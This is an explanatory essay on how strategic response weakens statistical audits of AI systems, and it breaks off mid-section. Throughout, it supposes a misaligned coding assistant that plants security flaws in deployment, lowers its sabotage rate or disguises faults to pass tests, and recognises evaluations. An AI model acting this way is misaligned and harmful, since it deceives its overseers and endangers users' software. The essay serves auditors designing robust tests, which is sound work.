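# How strategic response weakens statistical tests for misbehaving AI systems

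## What is being tested, and what it means for strategy to slow detection

An audit of an AI system is any procedure that judges the system from a sample of its behaviour. Developers, regulators and outside testers give the system a set of tasks, score what it does, and infer from the scores how it will act in use. In the standard statistical account, the more tests an auditor runs, the rarer the misbehaviour the auditor can expect to catch. That account was developed for things like batches of light bulbs, which don't change their behaviour because they are inspected. People sometimes do. For example, a taxpayer who expects an inspection keeps tidier books, and economists and computer scientists have worked out in some detail how this affects the inspector's chances. AI systems may also behave differently because of a test, and it is an open question how much of the standard account still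 holds when they do.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that has built a coding assistant and wants to know, before releasing it, whether it plants security flaws in the programs it writes. The company runs the assistant on 1,000 test tasks. If it is released, customers will use it 10,000 times. On each task, the assistant writes either secure code or code with a security flaw, and the company will release it only if all 1,000 test programs are secure. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it would prefer to plant flaws once it is in use.

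Suppose that a misaligned assistant plants a flaw in 1% of tasks, regardless of the occasion. The chance that it gets through the audit is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the audit finds no flaws, the company's probability of misalignment falls from 1 in 2 to less than 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this the naïve safety case. Its weak point is the assumption that the assistant is equally likely to plant a flaw on every occasion.

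In such a test, the *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the auditor holds until the evidence overturns it, in this case that the assistant is honest. A *false alarm* occurs when the audit flags an honest assistant. The *power* of the audit is the probability that it flags a misbehaving assistant, so an audit with 95% power misses one misbehaving assistant in twenty. Power means little without the false alarm rate, because an audit that flags every assistant has 100% power but can't distinguish honest assistants from misbehaving ones. The *sample size* is the number of tests that the auditor needs to reach a chosen power at a chosen false alarm rate.

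### Sample sizes for a system that does not adapt

How large the sample must be depends heavily on whether an honest system could have done the same thing by accident.

Some misbehaviour is unmistakable. An honest assistant does not insert a hidden password that lets a stranger into the customer's system, so a single instance settles the matter and false alarms do not arise. If the assistant does this in a share p of tasks, one test fails to reveal it with probability 1 − p, and m independent tests all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − p)^m. The auditor wants that number to be no larger than some tolerable miss probability, η. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, gives

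m ≈ ln(1/η) / p.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives this bound for an AI system that misbehaves only on rare trigger inputs, and adds that the first trigger takes 1/p tests to appear on average. If an assistant misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks and the target power is 95%, η is 0.05 and the formula gives ln(20)/0.001, or about 2,996 tests. The exact expression gives 2,995. The company's 1,000 tests would have a power of only 63% against such an assistant.

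The same calculation appears in work on red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds that requiring 299 prompts without a failure keeps the rate of false certification (a miss, from the regulator's side) below 5% if a harmful system fails on 1% of prompts. AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts, is large enough to meet that standard, but a test using it would more often than not miss a system that fails on 0.1% of prompts.

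Most security flaws are deniable, though. Programmers with no ill intent write them all the time, and so do honest AI systems. The auditor can then learn nothing from one flaw and has to look for an excess over the honest error rate. Suppose honest assistants leave a flaw in 1% of programs and a dishonest one adds a further 0.1 percentage points on purpose. Engineers face the same problem when they check whether a production line has begun to turn out more defective parts, and NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the usual formula for a one-sided test:

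N ≥ ( [ z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ] / (p₁ − p₀) )²

Here p₀ is the honest rate, p₁ is the dishonest rate, and z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the tolerated rates of false alarms and misses. If both tolerated rates are 5%, z₁ and z₂ are both 1.645. With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.011, the two square roots are 0.0995 and 0.1043. Multiplying their sum by 1.645 gives 0.3353. Dividing that by p₁ − p₀, which is 0.001, gives 335.3, and squaring the result gives about 112,000 tests. The handbook also recommends a correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve, which adds another 1,000.

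The test needs so many programs because the gap between the two assistants' expected flaw counts must be large compared with chance variation. In 112,000 programs, an honest assistant leaves about 1,120 flaws and the dishonest one about 1,230, and chance typically moves each count by 33 to 35. A threshold of about 1,175 is then about 1.645 standard deviations from both averages, as the two error rates require. With only 2,995 programs, the expected counts would be 30 and 33, chance would typically move each by more than 5, and the power would be roughly 15%.

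An auditor needs ten times as many tests when an unmistakable act becomes ten times rarer, but close to a hundred times as many when a deniable excess becomes ten times smaller. The excess requires more tests because it has to be distinguished from the random error in an observed rate, which shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

| Share of tasks with deliberate flaws | Tests needed if the flaws are unmistakable | Tests needed if they hide among honest errors at 1% |
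|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 1,550 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 112,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 10.8 million |

*All figures are for 95% power; the right-hand column also allows 5% false alarms.*

Both formulas assume that the tests are independent and that the rate p is the same throughout. They also concern the rate at which the system misbehaves *in the tests*, whereas the auditor cares about the rate in use. Kaur stresses that a harm rate depends on how testers provoke the model, how they score it and how they draw the sample, as well as on the model itself. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers test mostly on dry roads and sell to someone who lives where it snows. Ten thousand test miles without a failure would be weak evidence that the car is safe for that owner's commute.

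A *strategic response* is a change the audited party makes in its behaviour because of the test. The car's skidding is not strategic, because it would skid in the snow whether or not anyone had tested it, and engineers who thought of snow could test it there. If the engineers moved their trials to the snow, a car that responded strategically would start driving well in the snow, at least while they were watching.

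A system can be strategic without deliberating. Kovařík and colleagues count a system as strategic if it behaves *as if* it reasoned about the test, and one of their examples involves no reasoning. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers who wanted to keep replication rates low checked them in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every other episode. Training can shape an AI system in much the same way, by favouring whatever behaviour scores well in the situations where it is scored.

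### The auditor commits, the audited party answers

Once the audited party can respond, it matters who moves first. In the standard model, which game theorists call a Stackelberg competition, the auditor commits to a test and the audited party then chooses its *best response*, the behaviour that best serves its interests given that test. The auditor therefore works out how the audited party would respond to each possible test and picks the test that does best after that response, which is often different from the test that does best on past data.

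The auditor should go first in the model because an adversary can sometimes probe a detector before acting, as senders of spam routinely do with spam filters. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, considered the alternative, in which both sides choose at once and neither sees the other's choice, but its guarantees no longer hold when such probing is possible. Keeping the test secret may not prevent the problem, because, as Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification*, information about a classifier leaks and outsiders can often reconstruct it from its decisions. Most later work assumes that the audited party knows the classifier exactly, though *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who must estimate it from samples. Full knowledge is a pessimistic assumption for AI audits, but not an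 unreasonable one. As Kovařík and colleagues note, current systems train on a large fraction of the internet, where many benchmarks are available.

Three research traditions build on this order of moves.

Brückner and Scheffer introduced the *Stackelberg prediction game*, with email spam as their running example. A learner commits to a predictive model, such as a spam filter. A data generator, representing everyone who sends email, sees the model and changes the data it will face, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The learner chooses the model that will have the lowest loss after the data generator's best response. The two sides' goals need not be exact opposites, since a fraudster wants profit and doesn't care about the filter's error rate itself. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) still poses the problem this way,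 as one optimisation nested inside another.

Hardt and colleagues introduced *strategic classification*, which deals with people who want a favourable decision rather than with spam. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects people. The other, Contestant, knows the classifier and can change the features it sees, again at a cost. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features. In the paper's example, a school admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn this can buy an attic full of unread books. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected applicant gains 2 by getting in and will change features whenever reaching an acceptable set costs less than 2.

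*Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that change what they predict, whether or not anyone is trying to game them. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges more interest, and the higher interest makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, summarize the whole reaction in a *distribution map*, which assigns to each model the distribution of data that will appear once the model is in use. A model is then good if it predicts well on the data that results from its own use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea that predictions can change outcomes to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast disturbs the economy it describes.

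Performative prediction is the most general of the three. Strategic classification is the special case in which each person drawn from the original population makes their best response to the classifier, and the distribution map gives the resulting distribution of altered features with original labels. Perdomo and colleagues show that Jury's best classifier in this game is exactly the model with the lowest error on the data it induces. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) extends the translation to Stackelberg games in general, with the leader's move as the model and the follower's best reply as the distribution map. Within this framework, the spam game and the admissions game overlap, but neither contains the other. Hardt and colleagues call Brückner and Scheffer's paper the closest to their own, but they define the equilibrium over the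 whole population instead of a training sample and mostly study a different family of cost functions.

Performative prediction gains its extra generality by not modeling why the data shift, so it must assume something else about the shift. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), it assumes that the response is smooth, whereas the other models specify what the agents want.

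The coding assistant fits the admissions game fairly well. The company's release rule is the classifier, the code the assistant writes during the audit is the set of features, and its conduct in use is what the company wants to know. The cost is whatever the assistant gives up, by its own standards, when it writes secure code in a test. How much the audit reveals depends mostly on this cost. In Hardt and colleagues' game, if every applicant can reach acceptance at a cost of less than 2, Jury accepts everyone and the decision carries no information about any of them. Books are a poor test because they are cheap, and an audit is a poor test if a system that means to misbehave later gives up little by behaving well during it.

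### What slower detection can mean

The claim that strategy "slows" detection can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement about AI audits is about which one applies.

In the mildest case, the auditor needs a *larger sample size* but can still reach any power short of certainty. If an assistant stops inserting hidden passwords and instead writes flaws that look like ordinary bugs, in the same 0.1% of tasks, the number of tests needed rises from 2,995 (the middle column of the table) to about 112,000 (the right-hand column), some 37 times as many. The extra tests may be ruinously expensive for an auditor who pays human experts to read the code, but trivial for one who can automate the reading.

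Strategy can also put a *ceiling on power*, a limit on the chance of detection that more tests cannot raise. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which the assistant cannot tell tests from real use, so it must misbehave at the same rate in both. It gains from each flaw it plants in real use, but gains nothing if the company never releases it. If it faces 1,000 tests, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000, and it escapes detection about 37% of the time. If the company runs 10,000 tests, the best rate drops to about 1 in 10,000, and the chance of escape is still about 37%. An assistant that kept misbehaving at 1 in 1,000 would almost never escape 10,000 tests. The extra tests do not make the company more likely to catch the assistant, but they do reduce how often an assistant that escapes plants flaws, from about ten per 10,000 uses to one.

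In the worst case, the test provides *no information*. An honest and a dishonest system produce the same results with the same probabilities, so the test's power equals its false alarm rate at every sample size. Volkswagen's diesel cars came close to this. Their software detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode until the test ended, so a regulator who repeated the same test a thousand times would have collected a thousand good readings. The sample-size formulas give no answer in this case because p, the rate of misbehaviour in the tests, is zero.

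The independence assumption can fail even if a system does not recognise every test. Kaur considers a model that infers it is being evaluated and adopts one policy for the whole evaluation. All the results then depend on that one choice and together cannot reveal more than the choice does, so five hundred clean answers could provide little more evidence than one.

These possibilities lead to three views of AI audits. The first is that strategic response makes detection harder but still possible, because an auditor who anticipates the response can design the test around it. The second is that more tests are useless once the AI recognises them, because it will pass every one and misbehave only in use. The third is that tests still constrain an AI that cannot recognise them, because it cannot plan to misbehave in use without risking the same behaviour in front of the auditor.

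## The case that strategy makes detection costlier but still possible

A dishonest system passes an audit by making its behaviour look honest, but it can usually do this only up to a point. If some difference from honest behaviour always remains, enough samples will reveal it, however small. The theorems that support this argument come from two kinds of model. In one, the audited party disguises what it has already produced. In the other, it chooses how badly to behave, and some choices are worse for it than others.

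### Disguises and the distance they leave

*Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) studies an agent who draws *samples*, turns each one into a *signal*, and shows the auditor only the signals. A graph links each sample to the signals the agent can make from it. Good and bad agents both want to pass, so both present themselves as favourably as the graph allows.

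In the paper's running example, a university wants to hire a strong applied researcher and looks only at how many papers each candidate has at each conference. An applied idea can become a paper at KDD, a theoretical idea can become a paper at COLT, and an idea with both merits can go to either. NeurIPS takes all of them. Half of the applied researcher's ideas have both merits, 40% are purely applied and 10% are purely theoretical. For a theorist, whom the university does not want, half have both merits, 10% are purely applied and 40% are purely theoretical. If the applied researcher sends all her papers to NeurIPS, the theorist can do the same, and the committee cannot tell them apart. If she sends papers to KDD whenever she can, 90% of her work appears there, while the theorist cannot get above 60%. The committee's success therefore depends on the good candidate's choices as well as the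 bad one's.

The usual measure of how far apart two distributions lie is the *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Zhang and colleagues adapt it to disguises. Let g be the good agent's distribution of samples and b the bad agent's. The *directed total variation distance* from g to b is

d(g, b) = max over α of [ min over β of TV(α, β) ],

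where α runs over the signal distributions that the good agent can produce and β over those that the bad agent can produce. The good agent presents itself as well as it can, the bad agent then imitates it as closely as it can, and d(g, b) is the distance that remains. The distance is directed because swapping the two agents generally changes it.

The auditor must decide which signals to count. For any set A of signals, let pre(A) be the samples that an agent could turn into a signal in A. An agent cannot, on average, produce signals in A more often than it draws samples in pre(A), so if both agents produce them as often as they can, the good agent's lead on A is g(pre(A)) − b(pre(A)). Zhang and colleagues prove that the largest lead over all sets equals d(g, b). The auditor can therefore pick the set with the largest lead and count only how often its signals appear. For the hiring committee,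 that set contains only KDD, and the lead is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

The same calculation works for a coding assistant. Suppose an honest assistant writes clean programs 90% of the time, programs with a minor fault 9% of the time and programs with a serious fault 1% of the time. A dishonest one has rates of 70%, 10% and 20%. If neither can disguise anything, the best set to count is the clean programs, and the distance is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

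Now suppose that an assistant can write any serious fault so that the auditor takes the program for clean. The dishonest assistant can then show up to 90% clean programs. The honest one could show 91% if it hid its own serious faults too, so the lead on clean programs falls to 0.01. No other set gives a larger lead, but the set of all programs without a minor fault gives the same lead and makes a better test, because an honest assistant scores 91% on it without hiding anything and a dishonest one scores 90% whatever it hides. The auditor is then comparing only the rates of minor faults, 9% and 10%, and no longer measures the serious faults that are the reason for the audit, because the dishonest assistant can conceal them.

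The distance reaches zero if minor faults can also pass as clean. The dishonest assistant then hides 19 of its 20 percentage points of serious faults and one of its 10 points of minor faults, and shows the auditor exactly 90%, 9% and 1%. The distance can also reach zero when minor faults can't pass as clean. A dishonest assistant with rates of 70%, 9% and 21% has slightly more serious faults than the original one but no excess of minor faults, so it can imitate an honest assistant perfectly by hiding only serious faults.

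| Disguises available | Directed distance | Samples that suffice at 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 150 |
| Serious faults can pass as minor | 0.20 | 150 |
| Half of serious faults can pass as clean | 0.105 | about 540 |
| Nine in ten serious faults can pass as clean | 0.029 | about 7,100 |
| All serious faults can pass as clean | 0.01 | about 60,000 |
| Serious and minor faults can all pass as clean | 0 | no number suffices |

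The dishonest assistant gains nothing by passing serious faults off as minor, because the auditor detects it by its shortage of clean programs. The auditor can overcome partial concealment with a surprisingly small increase in sample size. Hiding the first half of the serious faults raises the required sample size less than fourfold, while hiding the last tenth raises it more than eightfold.

### What the remaining distance costs

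The test behind the last column is simple. The auditor takes the best set A, collects T signals, and accepts the agent if the share in A is at least g(pre(A)) − ε/2, where ε is the directed distance. This threshold lies halfway between the average share that the good agent can reach and the highest average share open to the bad one. The auditor misjudges an agent only if chance moves its share by ε/2 or more in the wrong direction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, limits the probability of this to exp(−Tε²/2). Both error rates are therefore at most δ when

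T ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / ε².

For δ = 5% and ε = 0.20, this is 2 × 2.996 / 0.04, or 150 samples. For ε = 0.01 it is about 60,000.

In general, no test can avoid needing a number of samples that grows with the square of 1/ε. Zhang and colleagues consider agents that have no disguises and an auditor who has to tell a fair coin from one with a bias of ε. With far fewer than 1/ε² tosses, every test accepts the two coins at rates that differ by less than a third. The constant can be smaller for a particular task, because the general bound has to hold for every pair of distributions with the same distance. To tell a 9% rate of minor faults from a 10% rate, the handbook formula for a one-sided test, which uses the actual variances, gives about 9,300 programs at 5% error. This one kind of disguise still greatly increases the sample needed, since the same formula gives about 40 programs when the auditor can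 compare clean rates of 90% and 70%.

A bad agent does no better against the counting test by adapting, that is, by choosing each disguise based on all the signals it has already sent. Whatever has happened so far, the chance that its next sample is one it can turn into a signal in A is still b(pre(A)). So if the distance is above zero, some test accepts the good agent and rejects the bad one with probabilities that both approach 1 as the sample grows, even if the bad agent adapts. If the distance is zero, the bad agent passes every test at least as often as the good one, at every sample size.

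### Several kinds of bad agent

So far the auditor has known exactly which bad agent to look for. With several candidates the cost can rise steeply, because the good agent may have to present itself differently against each. The applied researcher distinguishes herself from the theorist by sending more than 60% of her work to KDD. A weaker applied researcher, with fewer ideas that have both merits, could match her there, and she can only outdo that rival by sending more than half of her work to COLT. She cannot do both at once. Zhang and colleagues' solution is for her to alternate, favouring KDD in odd years and COLT in even ones. Their general test likewise sets aside a separate block of samples for each bad type, and with k good types and ℓ bad ones it needs

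T ≥ 2ℓ ln(kℓ/δ) / ε².

With one good type and ten bad ones, each at a distance of at least 0.01, that comes to about 1.06 million samples at 5% error.

Many disguises work in only one direction, and detection then takes far fewer samples. A musician applying to join a band can crop a recording to its best moments, but nobody can recover the full recording from the excerpt. Zhang and colleagues consider the case in which agents can always report a sample as it is and can chain disguises together, but can never reverse one. A good agent then protects itself best from imitation by reporting everything unaltered, so it no longer has to tailor its signals to each rival. All the comparisons can use the same samples, which removes the factor ℓ in front, and ten bad types require about 106,000 samples. Hiding faults in code fits this pattern if an assistant can make faulty programs look clean but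 not the reverse.

One-way disguises also allow a test that works against every bad distribution at a distance of at least ε, including those the auditor has not anticipated. The number of samples it needs depends on the *width* of the graph, which is the size of the largest set of outcomes in which none can pass as another. In the coding example with hidden serious faults, the width is two because minor faults cannot pass as other outcomes, nor other outcomes as minor faults, and the bound is about 110,000 samples. This test matters more for AI audits than the results for known opponents, because an auditor can often measure how honest systems behave but will rarely know the dishonest system's fault rates in advance.

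The auditor still has to find the right set of signals to count. With three kinds of signal there are only eight sets to check, but with 40 there are about a trillion. Zhang and colleagues show that even deciding whether the distance is zero or merely small is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method exists unless one also exists for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. An auditor could therefore be unable to work out how to detect an opponent even when detection is possible. A standard algorithm for network flows does find the best set quickly when the disguises are one-way.

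For AI, the most important assumption is that the bad agent cannot change its samples. The dishonest assistant writes serious faults 20% of the time during the audit, as it would anywhere else, and only then tries to hide them. If it could write clean code whenever it liked, it would in effect have a link from every kind of fault to a clean signal, and the distance would be zero. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the benefit of extra tests depends on substantive assumptions. This model at least makes it easy to check its assumption that dishonest systems do something too often and cannot conceal it.

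### An attacker with a preferred level of misbehaviour

In the disguise model, the attacker incurs no penalty for any disguise the graph permits. In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019) instead let the attacker change its underlying behaviour, and assign a penalty to each option. Their result concerns how fast the auditor's errors shrink as the sample grows.

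For two fixed distributions, p for honest behaviour and q for dishonest, the answer is classical. If the auditor holds the false alarm rate at a fixed level, the Chernoff–Stein lemma states that the lowest possible miss probability falls roughly as exp(−n D(p‖q)), where n is the number of samples and

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

is the *relative entropy*. It measures how strongly an average sample from an honest system speaks for honesty. The rate of exponential decline, in this case D(p‖q), is called the *error exponent*. To bring the miss probability down to η, the auditor needs about ln(1/η)/D(p‖q) samples.

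Suppose honest assistants fail on 1% of tasks. If a dishonest one fails on 5%, the relative entropy is 0.0247, and an auditor needs about 120 samples to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. If it fails on only 2%, the relative entropy is 0.0031 and the auditor needs about 960. Cutting the excess failure rate to a quarter therefore multiplies the required sample by eight. These figures use Stein's approximation, which is better for such comparisons than for planning an audit because it ignores terms that still matter at these sample sizes. With false alarms also limited to 5%, the handbook formula gives about 170 and 1,550 samples.

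In Yasodharan and Loiseau's game, an honest party always generates samples from p. An attacker chooses a distribution q from a set Q and incurs a cost c(q). Its payoff is the probability that it escapes detection, minus that cost. The defender sees n samples and tries to minimise a weighted sum of false alarms and misses. In a second version, it tries to minimise misses while keeping false alarms below a limit. An AI assistant with a preferred rate of sabotage fits the description of the attacker if any other rate serves its purposes less well.

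Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that a *Nash equilibrium* exists, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Under their assumptions, errors at every such equilibrium fall exponentially with n, at the rate of a classical test between p and q\*, the option the attacker would prefer if it could ignore detection. In the version with a limit on false alarms, the exponent is D(p‖q\*). As the sample grows, the defender becomes almost certain to catch the attacker whatever the attacker does. Restraint then adds almost nothing to the attacker's chance of escape but still requires giving up as much of what it wants, so the attacker settles on q\*. If q\* is a 5% failure rate, the auditor's long-run problem is the one that takes about 120 samples, and if it is 2%, the one that takes about 960. In a numerical example with an honest rate of 0.5 and a q\* of 0.8,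 the computed exponent approaches the predicted 0.054 as the number of samples rises from 10 to 300.

This result holds in the limit, so an auditor should be careful about using it to choose a sample size. Consider an audit of 170 tasks that flags any assistant with five or more failures. It raises a false alarm about 3% of the time. It has about a 93% chance of catching an assistant that fails on 5% of tasks, but only about a 25% chance of catching one that fails on 2%. An assistant that would prefer to fail on 5% of tasks would therefore benefit from dropping to 2% for an audit of this size, unless doing so meant giving up too much of what it gains by failing.

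### What the exponential decline depends on

Above all, the attacker must not be able to match honest behaviour. Yasodharan and Loiseau assume that Q is a closed set that does not contain p, which rules out both a perfect imitation and a series of options that come ever closer to one. In the coding example, the dishonest assistant's failure rate must have a floor, such as 2%. If its options ran down to the honest rate of 1%, the smallest relative entropy would be zero, and no single sample size would be enough for all of them. An auditor who cannot show that the system has such a floor can still set one by deciding how large an excess to tolerate, but the test will not cover smaller excesses.

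The theorem also requires the options to stay the same as the sample grows, so it does not apply to an agent that scales its misbehaviour to the number of tests.

The cost function also stays fixed, and Cao, Zhang and Zou (2022) object to this in *Adversarially robust sequential hypothesis testing*. In a long test the error probabilities vanish while the cost does not, so the attacker cares almost only about its cost. The paper therefore defines both sides' payoffs by error exponents, which do not vanish as the sample grows, so the attacker still has some reason to be hard to detect. In one example the attacker can corrupt any share of the data, and corrupting all of it minimizes its cost, but its best choice is to corrupt 93%. On this analysis, an auditor who expects the attacker to choose the lowest-cost option is too optimistic, though errors still fall exponentially.

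Another condition is that every option open to the attacker must be closer, in relative entropy, to the option it would choose if it faced no test than to honest behaviour. If an honest assistant fails on 1% of tasks and an attacker facing no test would fail on 5%, the dividing line is at about 2.5%. An attacker that can lower its failure rate to 2% is on the honest side of that line. In a large sample, a defender who weighed false alarms against misses and prepared only for the 5% rate would almost certainly clear such an attacker, so the attacker might well benefit from lowering its rate to 2%.

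Yasodharan and Loiseau give an example in which this condition fails. The honest rate is 0.5, and the attacker can choose any rate from 0.6 to 0.9 and would choose 0.9 if there were no test. Errors still decline exponentially, but the exponent settles at about 0.032 instead of the predicted 0.111, so the defender needs about three and a half times as many samples for the same accuracy. The condition may be unnecessary when the auditor limits false alarms and each task either succeeds or fails, because the range of failure rates that the test accepts then narrows towards the honest rate. Yasodharan and Loiseau believe that the condition is needed when there are more than two possible outcomes.

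The remaining assumptions are milder. One option must be cheaper than all the others, and every outcome must be possible under both honest and dishonest behaviour. The second assumption excludes unmistakable misbehaviour only because such misbehaviour would make the defender's task too easy.

### Planning for the worst option

An auditor who has no idea what restraint costs the system can ignore costs and prepare for the option that is hardest to detect. Brandão, Harrow and colleagues (2013), in *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements*, show that this works even against a much more flexible opponent. Their adversary sees every earlier sample and can choose a new distribution for each one. Honest behaviour may vary too, within a set P, while dishonest behaviour varies within Q. If both sets are closed and convex, the best error exponent is

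min D(p‖q), over all p in P and q in Q,

whenever this minimum is finite. That is the same exponent as for an opponent who picks the least detectable distribution once and never changes it, so in the long run the freedom to adapt is worth nothing.

The test compares how likely the data are under the closest pair of distributions, p\* and q\*, where q\* now stands for the least detectable option. Each sample adds the logarithm of p\*(x)/q\*(x) to a running total. If the system is honest, each sample raises the total by at least D(p\*‖q\*) on average, whichever member of P it came from. If the system is dishonest, the likelihood ratio of each new sample averages at most 1, however the adversary has responded to earlier samples. The product of all the ratios therefore also averages at most 1, so it is rarely huge, and the system passes only if it is huge. Because the proof covers every adversarial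 strategy against a fixed test, the auditor can publish the test in advance without weakening the guarantee.

Convexity means that any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. Brandão and colleagues give the example of an adversary with two coins, one that lands heads a third of the time and the other two thirds of the time. Neither is fair, but picking one at random before each toss produces exactly the same distribution of results as a fair coin. A gap between honest and dishonest behaviour must remain after this kind of mixing. Failure rates meet this condition because no mixture of rates of 2% or more averages below 2%.

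*Composite Classical and Quantum Channel Discrimination* (2023) describes an important limit on the adversary, who can select the distribution of the next sample but not the outcome. An assistant under this rule can fail more often on some tasks than on others, but its chance of failure is at least 2% on every task. If an honest assistant fails 1% of the time, the worst case for an auditor is an assistant that stays at 2% throughout, and the auditor then needs about 960 samples.

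### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

The auditor can avoid some of the extra sampling by not fixing the number of samples in advance. In a *sequential probability ratio test*, the auditor updates a running total of the evidence after each sample and continues until the total crosses one of two thresholds, one for flagging the system and one for clearing it. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Sequential Detection in Adversarial Environments* (Zhang and Zou, 2020) applies this test to the game in which attacking carries a penalty for the attacker. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to an adversary that can also influence the data when the null hypothesis is true. They prove that the sequential test and a suitable choice by the attacker form an equilibrium as the permitted error rates approach zero.

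When an attacker is present, the average number of samples is about ln(1/α)/D(q‖p), where α is the tolerated false alarm rate. The relative entropy now runs from q to p because the samples come from the attacker. With α at 5% and an honest failure rate of 1%, an assistant that fails on 5% of tasks is caught after about 73 tasks on average, and one that fails on 2% after about 770. Clearing an honest assistant takes about 120 tasks on average if the auditor is guarding against the 5% rate, and about 960 if guarding against the 2% rate. The comparable fixed samples were 170 and 1,550 tasks. Sequential testing therefore needs substantially fewer tasks, but most of the gap between the two opponents remains. The result still requires the attacker's options to resemble the expected attack more than they resemble honesty, and it assumes a memoryless attacker that picks a distribution at the start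 and keeps to it.

Later work relaxes some of these limits. Pan, Li and Tan (2022), in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game*, allow any number of hypotheses, so an auditor could separate honest, careless and malicious systems in one test. The adversary can distort the data under every hypothesis, up to a fixed bound that the auditor knows. The error exponents at equilibrium depend on the smallest relative entropies remaining between the distorted distributions, and the bound must be tight enough to keep these above zero.

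*Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) again allows the adversary to react to every past sample, and shows that a sequential test achieves strictly better error exponents than any fixed-length test. A fixed-length test has to trade false alarms against misses, whereas the sequential test attains the best exponent for both at once. It keeps two running totals, because the pair of distributions closest in one direction of relative entropy may differ from the pair closest in the other. For the assistant with a 2% floor, the averages of about 770 and 960 tasks therefore still hold, to the same approximation, when the assistant adjusts its failure rate after every task. The sets of honest and dishonest behaviour must again be closed, convex and disjoint, and the auditor has to know both before the test begins. An auditor who must learn a detector from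 examples seldom does.

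## Learning a detector while the audited party adapts to it

An auditor who learns a detector from examples always works with old data. The examples come from systems that were responding to an earlier detector, or to none, and the systems change their behaviour again when the auditor introduces a new one. Most research on this problem concerns spam filters, loan applications and school admissions. It has proved theorems about how hard it is to learn a detector, but these bound quantities such as the number of wrong decisions in a long series of cases, which is not the same as the power of an audit.

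### Building the senders' response into a spam filter

Brückner and Scheffer treat their spam game as an optimisation problem. Their filter represents an email as a list of numbers x that records which words it contains. It gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words present to get a score, w·x. A positive score means spam. The filter's designer has n past emails, x₁ to xₙ, with labels y₁ to yₙ, and expects the senders to alter them to x₁′ to xₙ′. The designer chooses the weights that minimise

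(1/n) Σ L(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖w‖²,

where L measures how badly a score fits its label and the second term discourages large weights. The senders, who can see the weights, choose the alterations that minimise

(1/n) Σ [ m(w·xᵢ′) + (R/2)‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖² ],

where m is what a sender loses from a high spam score and R sets the cost of altering an email.

Nested problems like this are hard to solve in general, so Brückner and Scheffer work out the senders' part by hand. If m is smooth and convex and the senders can reach any combination of features, their best alteration is

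xᵢ′ = xᵢ − (m′/R) w,

where m′ is the slope of m at the new score. In other words, they shift each email directly against the filter's weights. In the simplest case m is the score itself, so m′ is 1 and every score falls by ‖w‖²/R. A filter that relies on a few heavily weighted words therefore loses more to evasion than one that spreads small weights over many. Substituting the formula into the designer's problem leaves a single minimisation that standard software can handle, although it may find only a local optimum.

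Brückner and Scheffer tested this on four collections of email. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 in a collection, then used it to classify the later messages in chronological order. The best version of the game used a logistic curve for m. Counting only statistically significant differences, it beat ordinary logistic regression 57 times and lost 5. It also beat a version based on the assumption that senders want to maximise the filter's errors, by 48 to 9, so modelling spammers' real goals helped. The advantage nearly disappeared on a public benchmark that covers only about three months, probably because the spam had hardly changed in that time.

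The senders in these collections had never seen the filters in the experiment, though, so the results show how well a filter keeps working as spam drifts. Withstanding spammers who study the filter is harder. A model in which both sides move at once did about as well (14 significant wins, compared with 16), so the order of moves seems to have mattered little for this data.

### Fitting past data can fail completely

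Ordinary learning methods pick the rule with the fewest errors on past data. *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) uses an example with three kinds of case to show that such a rule can be worthless once people respond to it.

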